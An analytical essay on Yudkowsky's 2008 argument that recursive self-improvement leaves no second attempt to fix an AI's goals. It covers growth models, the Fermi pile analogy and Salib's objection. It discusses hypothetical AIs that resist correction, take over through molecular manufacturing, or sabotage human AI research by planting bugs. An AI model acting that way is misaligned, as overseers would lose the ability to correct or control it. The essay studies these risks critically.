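# How recursive self-improvement ruled out second attempts in the 2008 argument for a hard takeoff

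## The 2008 debate and its argument for a single attempt

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which a machine designs a machine more intelligent than itself, the new machine designs a still more intelligent one, and so on until the machines are far more intelligent than humans. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed the idea in 1965. According to the sceptical essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he had worked with Alan Turing as a cryptologist at Bletchley Park.

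He supposed that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses human beings in intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, it would design better machines than people can, and each of those would be better placed to design the next. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues instead describe a machine that makes itself smarter and then spots further opportunities for improvement. This version, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

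Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), drew a conclusion about safety from Good's idea. In 2008 he argued that recursive self-improvement could carry an AI from modest ability to overwhelming power, inside one project, before anybody could correct a mistake in its goals. Developers would have no chance to notice the mistake, fix it and run the system again with people still in control. Most engineering relies on second attempts. When users find faults in a program, for example, the company issues a patch. Yudkowsky claimed that AI developers would lose this option at a certain threshold of ability, and that they had to plan for losing it.

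### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

The blog Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as its primary authors, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Hanson became Yudkowsky's main critic, and in November and December 2008 the two argued on the blog, in a series of posts, about how suddenly AI would arrive. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to a short history of the dispute on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. MIRI collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

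"Foom" is the debaters' word for a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level or lower ability to vastly superhuman ability in minutes to months, too fast for people to respond. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation as big as animal or human brains, and that one as big as farming would not be enough.

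That opening led most of the debate to focus on whether one small group could outrun everybody else. In 2011 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario he had in mind. In it, a programming team much like the teams of the day acquires some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson gave this a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it. But he thought it was far from the most likely course of events because, in his view, minds get their power mostly from a large stock of accumulated content.

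Early in the debate, on 16 November, Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and he used "unfriendly" for an innovation that has this effect. Yudkowsky objected that he had never used the word that way. He used "Friendly", with a capital F, for an AI with benevolent goals of the kind its makers intend, and for the techniques needed to build one, a problem now called alignment. By his definition, a mind more powerful than every other could be perfectly Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson reworded his sentence. The correction separates the question of how concentrated power will become from the question of what the powerful system will want. An argument that there will be no second attempt needs an answer to both, and the debaters spent far more time on the first.

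### The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

The arguments in the debate are mostly about speed, not second attempts. Posts such as "Cascades, Cycles, Insight...", "...Recursion, Magic", "Hard Takeoff" and "Sustained Strong Recursion" give reasons to expect a sudden jump in ability but don't explain what a jump would mean for correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky had explained that in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (Oxford University Press, 2008).

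The reasoning is older than the debate. Yudkowsky (2006) dated his draft 31 August 2006 and thanked Hanson, among others, for comments on it. Yudkowsky announced the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI.

One passage of the chapter describes an AI that develops in stages. In the developmental stage the programmers have the upper hand. Yudkowsky means that they are smarter, more creative and more cunning than the AI and can change its source code without its consent, not that they control the electricity. Once the AI becomes superhumanly intelligent, he writes, humans are very unlikely to modify it unless it agrees, and they must rely on the goals they gave it earlier. If those goals work in some unforeseen way, the AI may resist correction and, being smarter, "probably win". These hedges are new and may be deliberate. In the draft he had written that such an AI "surely could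 not" be modified without its consent.

Another passage connects this to speed. Yudkowsky argues that because an AI might make a sharp, large leap in intelligence, the techniques meant to make it Friendly must meet a higher standard. They must work even if the programmers cannot monitor the AI or rewrite it against its will, and cannot threaten it with superior force. They also must not depend on the programmers controlling a "reward button", because a smarter AI could take it from them. The programmers should even assume that the AI has complete access to its own code. If the AI ever wants to make itself un-Friendly, the technique has already failed, even if a lock on the code stops the change. Yudkowsky allows other precautions as extras, but calls none of them safe unless the AI does not want to hurt people.

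Engineers already follow a rule like this when they cannot repair a product after release. Yudkowsky's example is a computer chip with 155 million transistors. Nobody can patch the chip after release, so its designers guide a theorem-proving program through a formal proof that the design is correct. He suggests that an AI might check changes to its own code the same way and so keep its goals stable through many rewrites. He offers this as a hope for Friendly AI, but the method would preserve a mistaken goal just as well.

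Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky considers what follows if the outcome for humanity depends on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence, which he calls a first-mover effect. People would then need to build Friendly AI only in one place and at one time, but somebody must get it right "on the first try", before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He adds that if no sharp jumps in intelligence appear, it should be possible to switch strategies and aim for a majority of AIs being Friendly. His 2008 argument for a single attempt therefore depended on a sharp jump.

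The claim that there will be no second attempt can be read as a forecast or as a design rule. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming that jumps may be arbitrarily large: the assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building AI that they do not understand, and he thinks large jumps are probable in the real world. Only the third is a forecast. The first two support a design rule against building an AI whose safety depends on a second attempt. The forecast is only as reliable as its premises, while the design rule requires only that nobody can safely exclude them.

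Yudkowsky defends the rule with a comparison to bridges. A bridge built for trucks will also carry cars, but not necessarily the reverse, so engineers should prepare for the heavier load. He concludes that preparing for the extreme case should leave people better off even if that case never comes. This is less obvious for AI, because trucks and cars press on a bridge in the same way, while preparation for a sudden jump may compete for people and time with methods that suit a slow rise, such as long periods of supervised use. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that, in a field where slow improvement was the cautious assumption, he would demand plans that still work if an AI stays near human level for years.

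### Three ways of correcting a mistake

"Correction" can mean several things, and the 2008 texts do not distinguish between them. The following division is this report's reconstruction, not Yudkowsky's own.

In the strict sense, a retry means repairing an AI after it fails. Its makers see that the running system has the wrong goals, stop it, change it and start it again. Yudkowsky has this kind of retry in mind when he contrasts the developmental stage with what comes after.

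An AI's makers can also learn from weaker systems beforehand. Having watched less capable AIs go wrong when failures did little harm, they build the lessons into the system that could do real damage, rather than repairing it afterward. Yudkowsky writes that it is acceptable to fail at both building AI and making it Friendly, or to succeed at both, but unacceptable to succeed at AI and fail at Friendliness. A project that produces a feeble AI with bad goals has lost some money and can try again.

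The remaining way to recover from a mistake is for outsiders, such as regulators, rival laboratories or other AIs, to find it or contain the damage. This works in a world sketched in the chapter, where the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers there copy each other's successes. A legislature might require them to publish their Friendliness strategies, or penalize those whose AIs cause harm. Some mistakes would still get through, but civilization would absorb them, much as it absorbed the damage that criminals and fanatics could do before nuclear and biological weapons existed.

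A fast jump inside one project threatens all of these. Repair fails if the AI is stronger than the people who want to repair it. Outside checks fail if no outsider is close enough in power to matter by the time the trouble shows. Learning from weaker systems becomes harder because a jump leaves few intermediate systems to study. Even without a fast jump, lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones.

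### The argument as a chain

Yudkowsky never set his case out as a numbered argument. Reconstructed from the chapter and the posts, it runs like this:

1. An AI can improve its own ability to make improvements.
2. The returns on doing so stay high over a long range of ability.
3. The resulting rise is fast compared with the time people need to respond.
4. The rise happens inside one project.
5. The resulting gap in power lets the AI resist correction.
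6. An AI with the wrong goals would resist correction.
7. Weaker systems do not teach their makers enough beforehand.

Conclusion: the goals present at the threshold are final.

Yudkowsky did not think that every mistake is permanent, because an AI could correct its programmers' errors about facts. He imagines that Charles Babbage had lived before Copernicus and that programmers of that age had built a general AI. If they had understood inference well enough, the AI would eventually have corrected their belief that the Sun circles the Earth. But he considers it folly to program in a fixed decision, such as a favourite political system, without instructing the AI to re-examine it once it knows more.

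The makers might try to program the AI to re-examine its goals. Yudkowsky considers code that does what its programmers meant rather than what they wrote, and treats it as a serious technical challenge. His earlier work *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in a passage that the Alignment Forum reproduces, describes a mechanism by which an AI could recover from errors in its top-level goals, and another by which it could recover from errors in the first mechanism. These mechanisms would provide a second chance of a sort, but the makers have to install them before the threshold, and the mechanisms have to work. Yudkowsky illustrates how such code could fail with an AI that is told to maximize its programmer's satisfaction with the code and rewrites the programmer's brain to be satisfied. On the best reading of the argument, whatever process the AI uses to settle its goals is final.

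### Argued and assumed

Of Yudkowsky's defences of the seven premises, the most original is for the first, that an AI can improve its own ability to improve. He makes it in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2008 post reprinted on Read the Sequences. He measures a mind by its optimization power, its ability to hit a small target in a large space of possible outcomes or designs. Car parts put together at random would almost certainly not form a vehicle, so whatever process produced the car hit a very small target. Natural selection and human thought both have this power, but in very different amounts. Selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

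Yudkowsky then distinguishes the process that does the optimizing from the things it optimizes. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes hardly ever change how natural selection works. Sexual recombination is one of the few exceptions, and biologists structure the history of life around these exceptions. Human discoveries accumulate, but the brain that makes them has stayed the same since people invented agriculture. Writing and science changed only how people use it. An AI that could redesign itself down to the machine code would have no such fixed layer, so Yudkowsky refuses to extrapolate past economic or biological growth beyond its arrival.

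This is a persuasive account of why such an AI would be new, but it assumes that the AI's intelligence sits in code that a sufficiently able programmer, human or artificial, could read and improve. Elsewhere in his chapter, Yudkowsky complains that neural networks are opaque and that even their users don't know how they reach decisions. An AI built from neural networks might understand its own workings little better than its makers do. It could still build a successor, as Good's machine does, but the description of a mind editing its own source code would no longer fit.

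The claim that returns stay high has much weaker support. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that each further step of intelligence might take exponentially more effort. He answers that natural selection pushed on the human line with roughly constant force, and that successive gains do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. He also points to the first nuclear pile, where the reaction began to sustain itself once each fission set off, on average, slightly more than one other. These comparisons show that a runaway is possible, but not that self-improving AI would exceed the threshold for one. Yudkowsky admits that he is reasoning by analogy and that such analogies are good at best for qualitative predictions. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the returns on using the output of thinking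 to produce better or more thinking. This suggests that the 2008 texts had not settled the issue.

He bases his argument about speed on hardware. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and he calculates that physics allows a brain to run a million times faster than a human one, living through a subjective year every 31 seconds. The calculation is not a forecast for any given machine. He compares judging future AI by the slow pace of AI research to confusing the speed of physicists with the speed of nuclear reactions.

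In the chapter, Yudkowsky comes closer to assuming than arguing that the rise would happen in one project. In one of his first-mover scenarios, he supposes that AI projects are so sparse that no second AI reaches the threshold before the first can overcome all opposition. In another, the competitors are close, and an AI that masters molecular manufacturing six hours before its rival disables the rival's research. He made a fuller case for locality in the debate, under pressure from Hanson.

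Yudkowsky argues that a gap in intelligence would become a gap in power, as it did when humans beat lions without having better claws. He writes that a fast mind with no hands would look for the shortest route to tools that act at its own speed. He sketches one route, which uses made-to-order DNA and custom proteins to reach molecular manufacturing and might take about a week. He says this scenario is only one he thought of himself. Doubts about the chemistry don't refute his argument, because he holds that a capable planner would find another route if one were blocked. Readers can reasonably reply that an unspecified route is hard to assess.

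The premise that an AI with wrong goals would resist correction seems to conflict with the rest of the chapter. Yudkowsky coins the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence would do something, such as bake cheesecakes the size of cities, just because it could. One of his examples is the inference that an AI able to overwhelm human resistance would choose to do so. He also warns against generalizing over all possible minds.

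Yudkowsky partly explains why a badly aimed AI would resist correction. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he judges the pill by his current values. An AI that judges a proposed change to its goals by its present goals has the same reason to refuse. It need not hate people to be dangerous, if it can use their atoms for something else. But the pill argument only covers AIs that have goals for the future and foresee how the change would affect those goals. Yudkowsky leaves open whether every badly aimed AI would be like this, and writes only that the AI "may" resist. That possibility is enough to support the design rule, but the forecast needs a stronger claim.

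The last premise, that researchers cannot learn enough from weaker systems, rests mainly on a story. In it, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers hold back half of their photographs for testing, and the network classifies all of those correctly. But when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, but he insists that such failures are a real concern in building and testing neural networks.

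He applies it to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. While the AI is weak, it may be able to produce smiling faces only by helping people, but once it is strong, it might satisfy the same goal by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. No early test would reveal the difference, because the AI could not yet produce the bad outcome. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank classifier does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and he proposed a scheme in which expressions of human agreement also train the recognition of happiness.

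The example shows that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of good behaviour in a strong one, but it doesn't show that makers will not learn enough in time, which the argument also needs. In the story, the Pentagon found the fault by running its own test, and people who have heard the story since know to check the weather. Researchers who see a weak system fail in this way learn something about that class of failure, even if they cannot foresee the particular failure that a more capable system will have. To support the missing premise, Yudkowsky has to return to the jump, which shortens the time makers have to learn such lessons.

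## How reinvested gains were supposed to outrun human correction

Yudkowsky defended the argument's first three premises, on self-improvement, its returns and its speed, together in blog posts from late November and early December 2008. He expected the AI's rise to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and to leave it able to make technical advances that would take people decades.

The basic case in the 2008 argument is an AI assigned a seemingly ordinary programming job, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. A human programmer who solved this problem would still have the same brain afterward. But if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and bring a better memory to its next job.

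One commenter, a professional programmer, doubted that the task was well defined, since a new algorithm might store data faster but retrieve it more slowly. He also didn't expect to improve most standard algorithms by much. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and therefore which trade-offs were worth making. An AI without that understanding would depend on human programmers to improve it. By this account, an AI can drive its own improvement only late in its development, after a period in which people do most of the work.

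### From one bond to compound interest

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December 2008, Yudkowsky explained the mathematics with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year. He spends the $500 and thinks he has understood the idea. But his cumulative earnings still grow in a straight line, only very slightly steeper, at $100,500 a year instead of $100,000.

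In general, if y is the total so far, t is the time and m is a fixed income per unit of time, then y = mt. Now let the friend put every coupon into more bonds. The total then grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dy/dt = my

If y starts at 1, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is exponential growth. The friend eventually agrees to start with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and to reinvest 80% of the coupons. That makes m equal to 0.04, so his holding doubles about every 17 years. The bonds still pay 5%, but his holding grows because he now uses the coupons to buy more of them.

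Yudkowsky's general method for modeling reinvested gains was to replace y = F(t), the curve that describes progress when the source of effort stays fixed, with dy/dt = F(y). The rate of progress then depends on accumulated results instead of elapsed time. He called this replacement "adding a recursion".

He also proposed testing whether a real process works this way by asking what an unexpected $10,000 would do to the friend's earning power. If he buys one $100 bond every year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, his earning power rises. If he invests a thousandth of everything, the loop is real but so weak that any stronger one will soon outgrow it.

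Tim Tyler, a commenter, had argued that Moore's law (then usually understood as a doubling of computing power every 18 months) was already recursive, because engineers design chips on computers. To test this claim, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers machines from 1998, or sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would rise to 19 months with the older machines or fall to 17 with the newer ones. Another commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and pay somewhat more for computing, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. He acknowledged that he had no data from Intel.

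### Loops that die out and loops that grow

Yudkowsky's simplest example of a loop that fails is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. Running the compiler on its own source code can produce a faster compiler. Normally the process ends there, because the faster compiler produces the same code as the slower one. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception, a compiler that searches for improvements until its time runs out, so that a faster version finds more of them.

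If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the faster version gets 20% more optimizing done, which brings the total gain to 24%. The next two passes bring it to 24.8% and then 24.96%. Each gain produces another gain one-fifth its size, and the series 20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + ... adds up to 25. The compiler therefore never becomes more than 25% faster, however many passes follow.

The one-fifth is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. When k is below 1, an initial gain grows to at most 1/(1 − k) times its original size and then stops growing. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, also stopped improving in this way.

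Hanson had offered a more ambitious candidate in Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in the 1960s to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing computers. Hanson suggested that Engelbart's programme resembled his own imaginary company, UberTool, and asked why it had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools contributed too little to their own improvement. Cutting and pasting text is useful, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences, and the brain still has to do that unaided. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort goes into handling the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% shrinks to 2%. It shrinks again if most of the technology he depends on comes from outside his laboratory, because his tools speed up only the part he makes himself. Yudkowsky thought the case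 would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson found it hard to believe Yudkowsky's figure that modern tools make an office worker only 10% more productive. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gains that go into making better tools. This distinction is fair, but it makes k hard to observe. A country could have rapidly rising productivity and a small k, or the reverse, and nobody in 2008 had measured how much of the gain went into making better tools.

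To illustrate a loop with k above 1, Yudkowsky reused the nuclear pile from his chapter. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November 2008, he described how Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In the pile, k was the average number of neutrons from one fission that caused another fission. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

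On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would not level off. He ran the pile for 28 minutes with k at 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argues that a k of 0.9994 would have looked almost identical on paper, but the reaction would have died out. It would have been badly wrong to assume that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

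The factor k determines whether a process grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes, a point Yudkowsky did not draw out. At k = 1.0006 the reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double, so a doubling every two minutes implies that a round lasted about a tenth of a second. If a round of self-improvement took a month, the same k would give a doubling time of about 96 years. The pile supports the first two premises, in that a small change can tip a process into sustained growth, but not the third, because the speed of an AI's rise depends on a cycle time that the analogy doesn't supply.

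The people in the squash court also kept control. At 11:30 that morning an emergency rod dropped automatically and shut the pile down, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. They came back at two o'clock for a second attempt. Even after the pile crossed the threshold that afternoon, they could have shut it down and tried again, because the reaction grew slowly enough for people to manage and the uranium could not stop them from inserting the rod.

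Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a reactor repeats the same event, while an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. He suggested ignoring the individual improvements and asking roughly what the AI's average k is. Tyrrell, a commenter on the post, thought the Fermi story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had used a model to predict what would happen at layer 57, and in the debate it was Hanson who claimed to have a model, while Yudkowsky warned that models can fail. Another reader replied that Hanson's model, a line drawn through a handful of historical events, was nothing like Fermi's.

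### Researchers on their own chips

To show what a strong loop could do, *Sustained Strong Recursion* returns to the Intel engineers but supposes that they are now uploads, software copies of human minds, running on chips from their own factories. Everybody else runs on the same chips, so there are still customers and investors, and robots provide hands and eyes that speed up at the same rate as the chips.

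In the ordinary world, computer speed s rises exponentially with time. In suitable units, s = e^t. Yudkowsky interprets this as a law about research: chips improve because engineers have spent time thinking about them, not because the Earth has gone round the Sun. Biological engineers think at a constant speed, so the historical record fits both interpretations equally well. They come apart once the engineers speed up. Let y be the time that the engineers have lived through, and t the time on the calendar outside. Their time passes at the speed of their computers, which depends on how much research they have already done. So

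dy/dt = e^y

Moving the y terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the quantity in brackets shrinks to zero and y grows without limit. The engineers live through infinitely many years before a fixed date on the outside calendar. An exponential, however steep, has a finite value on every date.

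The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every 18 months of the engineers' own time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The infinite series adds up to 36 months. This assumes the engineers get faster chips only at the end of each step. If they move onto better chips continuously, the equation is dy/dt = 2^(y/18), where y is the engineers' own time and t is calendar time, both in months. The curve then diverges after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26.

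Even this runaway leaves some time to respond. In the continuous version, the engineers reach twice human speed after 13 months, four times after 19 and a half, and more than 25 times after 25. Their speed then becomes infinite within another month. A government would have about a year to act if it took alarm at the first doubling, but less than three months if it waited for a tenfold speedup.

Yudkowsky didn't believe in the infinity, since known physics rules out unlimited computation in a finite time. He also showed how the model could include obstacles. Suppose that in the ordinary world chips would stagnate from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030. The uploaded engineers would still need ten years of work to get past the obstacle. But if they had run at human speed in 2008, eight doublings would have made them 256 times faster by 2020, so only about two weeks would pass in the outside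 world. The model also passes the windfall test, because chips from six doublings ahead would make the engineers' progress, seen from outside, 64 times faster.

He used the model of engineers running on their own chips to illustrate how the shape of growth differs between using a tool and being made of it. He attached more warnings to this model than to anything else in the series, and called it "not the tiniest bit realistic". It leaves out how a whole civilization got into the computers. It also lets minds become faster but not smarter, which he thought missed the interesting part of the problem, because a chimpanzee given a hundred years cannot do what a human does in 95. He called Moore's law a red herring for forecasting AI. In another post he quoted a line he had written years earlier, asking what happens to an 18-month doubling time once computers do the research, and said it now sounded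 horrifyingly naive. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers.

Hanson replied in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and lacked the usual ingredients of the simplest standard growth models. He also thought that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. One was accelerating growth, and whether sped-up researchers are recursive in that sense is an open question. The other was a loop in which each factor encourages the next, which may exist without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither, only the replacement of y = F(t) by dy/dt = F(y), and that most AIs would not shoot upward under it. He said that a loop whose current output is flat could stay stuck for a billion years.

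He added that with sublinear returns, where doubling the input less than doubles the output, the recursive version would be slower than the original. This is not true in general. If progress under constant effort follows the square root of time, the recipe gives dy/dt = √y, which grows as t²/4 and soon overtakes √t. Feedback speeds up progress even in this case, but the growth is not exponential and does not reach infinity in finite time. Many growth rates lie between a loop that stalls and one that explodes, and the next step of the argument depended on that range being narrow.

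### Flatline or explode

Yudkowsky claimed that when a long, uneven chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it should either stall or grow explosively. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, with its irregularities in the right places. He called this narrow set of conditions the "soft takeoff keyhole".

He again appealed to history. Brains had improved at a steady or rising rate under natural selection, and technology had then grown exponentially or faster with no change in the brain. He could see no reasonable way to feed these two curves into each other and get progress at a human pace. He admitted small loopholes. For example, deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, or all the curves might change just beyond the observed range.

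A commenter wanted better support for this claim, since the intuition holds only if nothing in the process slows it down. He argued that people who keep working on a single subject, such as faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same rate. Yudkowsky asked for an example of such a brake that history had not already nearly ruled out. The brakes he could see on the human economy were bureaucracies with bad incentives, and he didn't expect an AI to contain any. The comment thread had few of the measurements needed to settle whether returns diminish.

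Another commenter later made the simpler objection that the constant m in the equation dy/dt = my can take any value, and no value separates fast from slow. If m is 0.05 per year, a thousandfold rise takes about 138 years. If m is 10, it takes about eight months, and if m is 100, about 25 days. The mathematics has one sharp boundary, at k = 1, but a process just above it can be very slow, as Fermi's pile shows.

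Yudkowsky had already answered a related complaint, from a reader who thought that someone who had given up on numerical forecasts should not rule out the middle of the range. He replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different task from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. In the rest of his reply, reproduced on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, he said that most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for people, who find Earth's temperatures normal because they have known nothing else. In the same way, he thought, most possible speeds for an AI's growth are far slower or far faster than human affairs, and he claimed only that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole".

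This deals with the point about m, because the keyhole is now a band of speeds rather than a special value in an equation. But Yudkowsky now has to show that m is likely to fall outside that band. Suppose that a human-paced takeoff means a thousandfold rise that takes between one year and a hundred. Then m must lie between about 0.07 and 7 per year, a hundredfold range. That range is narrow if m might be anything across twenty orders of magnitude, but wide if there is reason to expect m to start somewhere near the pace of existing research. The reader who had complained gave such a reason. People would do all the work of improving the AI at first, possibly for many years, and even later the AI would need the human economy to build its parts.

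Yudkowsky called this type of argument an "antiprediction", which he described in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (9 December 2008) as a forecast that sounds bold only because narrow human experience has distorted people's sense of the possibilities. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the piece in a rerun of the old series, the commenter DanielLC pointed out that the real antiprediction would be "less than a week or more than a century". Predicting "less than a week" alone takes further evidence. This seems logically right to me, because excluding the human timescale leaves slower timescales as open as faster ones.

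A different commenter, on the original post, thought Yudkowsky kept proving the wrong thing. Growth might eventually become too fast for human timescales, but progress to the first genius-level AI might still happen on a human timescale.

The shape of a curve and its speed are separate matters, and a small model (not one of Yudkowsky's) makes this easy to see. Let y be an AI's ability, starting at 1, let t be time in years, and let

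dy/dt = m·y^a

The exponent a measures how strongly ability feeds back into growth. When a = 1, the curve is exponential. When a is above 1, the curve diverges at a finite date, as in the example of the engineers and their chips. When a is below 1, the curve never diverges, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. For any a other than 1, the solution satisfies y^(1−a) = 1 + (1 − a)mt.

If a = 1.1 and m = 0.1, then y = (1 − t/100)^(−10), which becomes infinite after 100 years. If a = 0.9 and m = 10, then y = (1 + t)^10, which is always finite.

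| Curve | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years | Diverges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1, m = 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 1,024 | After 100 years |
| a = 1, m = 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 148 | Never |
| a = 0.9, m = 10 | 1,024 | about 26 billion | about 10^17 | Never |

The explosive curve takes half a century to reach the level that the curve with diminishing returns reaches in a year. Yudkowsky's premise about speed requires the AI to cover the dangerous stretch of ability quickly, which it can do with a large m and mildly diminishing returns. Self-improvement that is explosive in the mathematical sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for outrunning people. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky acknowledged that very little work had yet treated Good's thesis formally.

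### Whether an AI would want a better successor

All of this assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so, usually on the grounds that greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If their goals differ, the new AI will compete with its maker and win. An AI that understood this and could not align its successor would have reason not to build one. Salib adds that an AI's reasons and fears can be read as metaphor, as long as the AI acts as if it had them.

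A commenter had the same thought in 2008. He expected an AI's mind to consist mostly of a vast number of learned connections, which the AI could not understand well enough to rewrite. It might still build a better AI from scratch, but then it would face the same dilemma over its successor's friendliness that people face over AI. Another reader replied that the AI need not start from scratch, and that rewriting itself and building a successor are much the same. He granted that keeping the goals intact might be somewhat harder with entirely new code.

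Salib considers several ways an AI might escape the dilemma. It could copy its own goal into the successor, but a successor with the goal "maximize the paper clips that I make" would count only its own paper clips and compete with the first AI for steel. The two could instead share a scoring function, so that neither gains at the other's expense. Salib replies that a trained AI may not care about the function that trained it. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A successor trained on the same scores might likewise learn a different goal from its maker's.

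An AI could also make exact copies of itself, or run the same mind on faster hardware. Salib considers both options safer for the AI, but still risky. Copies with self-centred goals still compete, large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended, and a much faster mind might develop new priorities. Building a chip factory would also give people a chance to notice what the AI was doing. These replies are weaker than his main argument because they show only that some risk remains, and an AI might accept a small risk for a large gain. Faster hardware is also the same improvement that the engineers receive in Yudkowsky's model.

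Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities that Salib considers: improving AI, understanding the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor. An AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself would have nothing to fear from them and would improve itself as far as it could. Salib thinks an AI will most likely understand the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and then learn to align its successors, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

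Competition could push AIs into improving themselves even if each would prefer that none did, much as it pushes companies and countries. Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people, because they could inspect one another's code and there might be only a few of them. He concedes that people could keep improving AI themselves, and suggests that the AIs might then sabotage the research by corrupting data or planting bugs. He also excludes from his argument narrow tools that people use to improve AI but that have no conception of their own goals. An AI that expects its makers to replace it anyway has a further reason to risk improving itself, because a successor that shares some of its goals may be better than one that shares none.

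Another answer to Salib's objection is Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that checks changes to its own code by formal proof. An AI that could do this could align its successor with its own goals, whatever they were, and the objection would no longer apply. The objection is therefore much stronger against AIs made of opaque neural networks than against the self-editing program Yudkowsky had in mind.

Salib's argument is also less reassuring about second attempts than it first appears. An AI that refuses to build a successor because the successor might have different goals has the same reason to resist when people want to change its own goals. The argument therefore weakens the premise that growth will be fast but strengthens the premise that a badly aimed AI will resist correction. If Salib is right, people would face an AI that resists correction but has about the same ability as they do, and they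 might well be able to overrule it.

### The time left for repair

If repairing an AI took six months from the first visible sign that its goals were wrong, an AI on the curve with a = 0.9 and m = 10 would become about 58 times as capable in that time. An AI on the curve that explodes after a century would become about 5% more capable, and people could repair it much as they would any other program.

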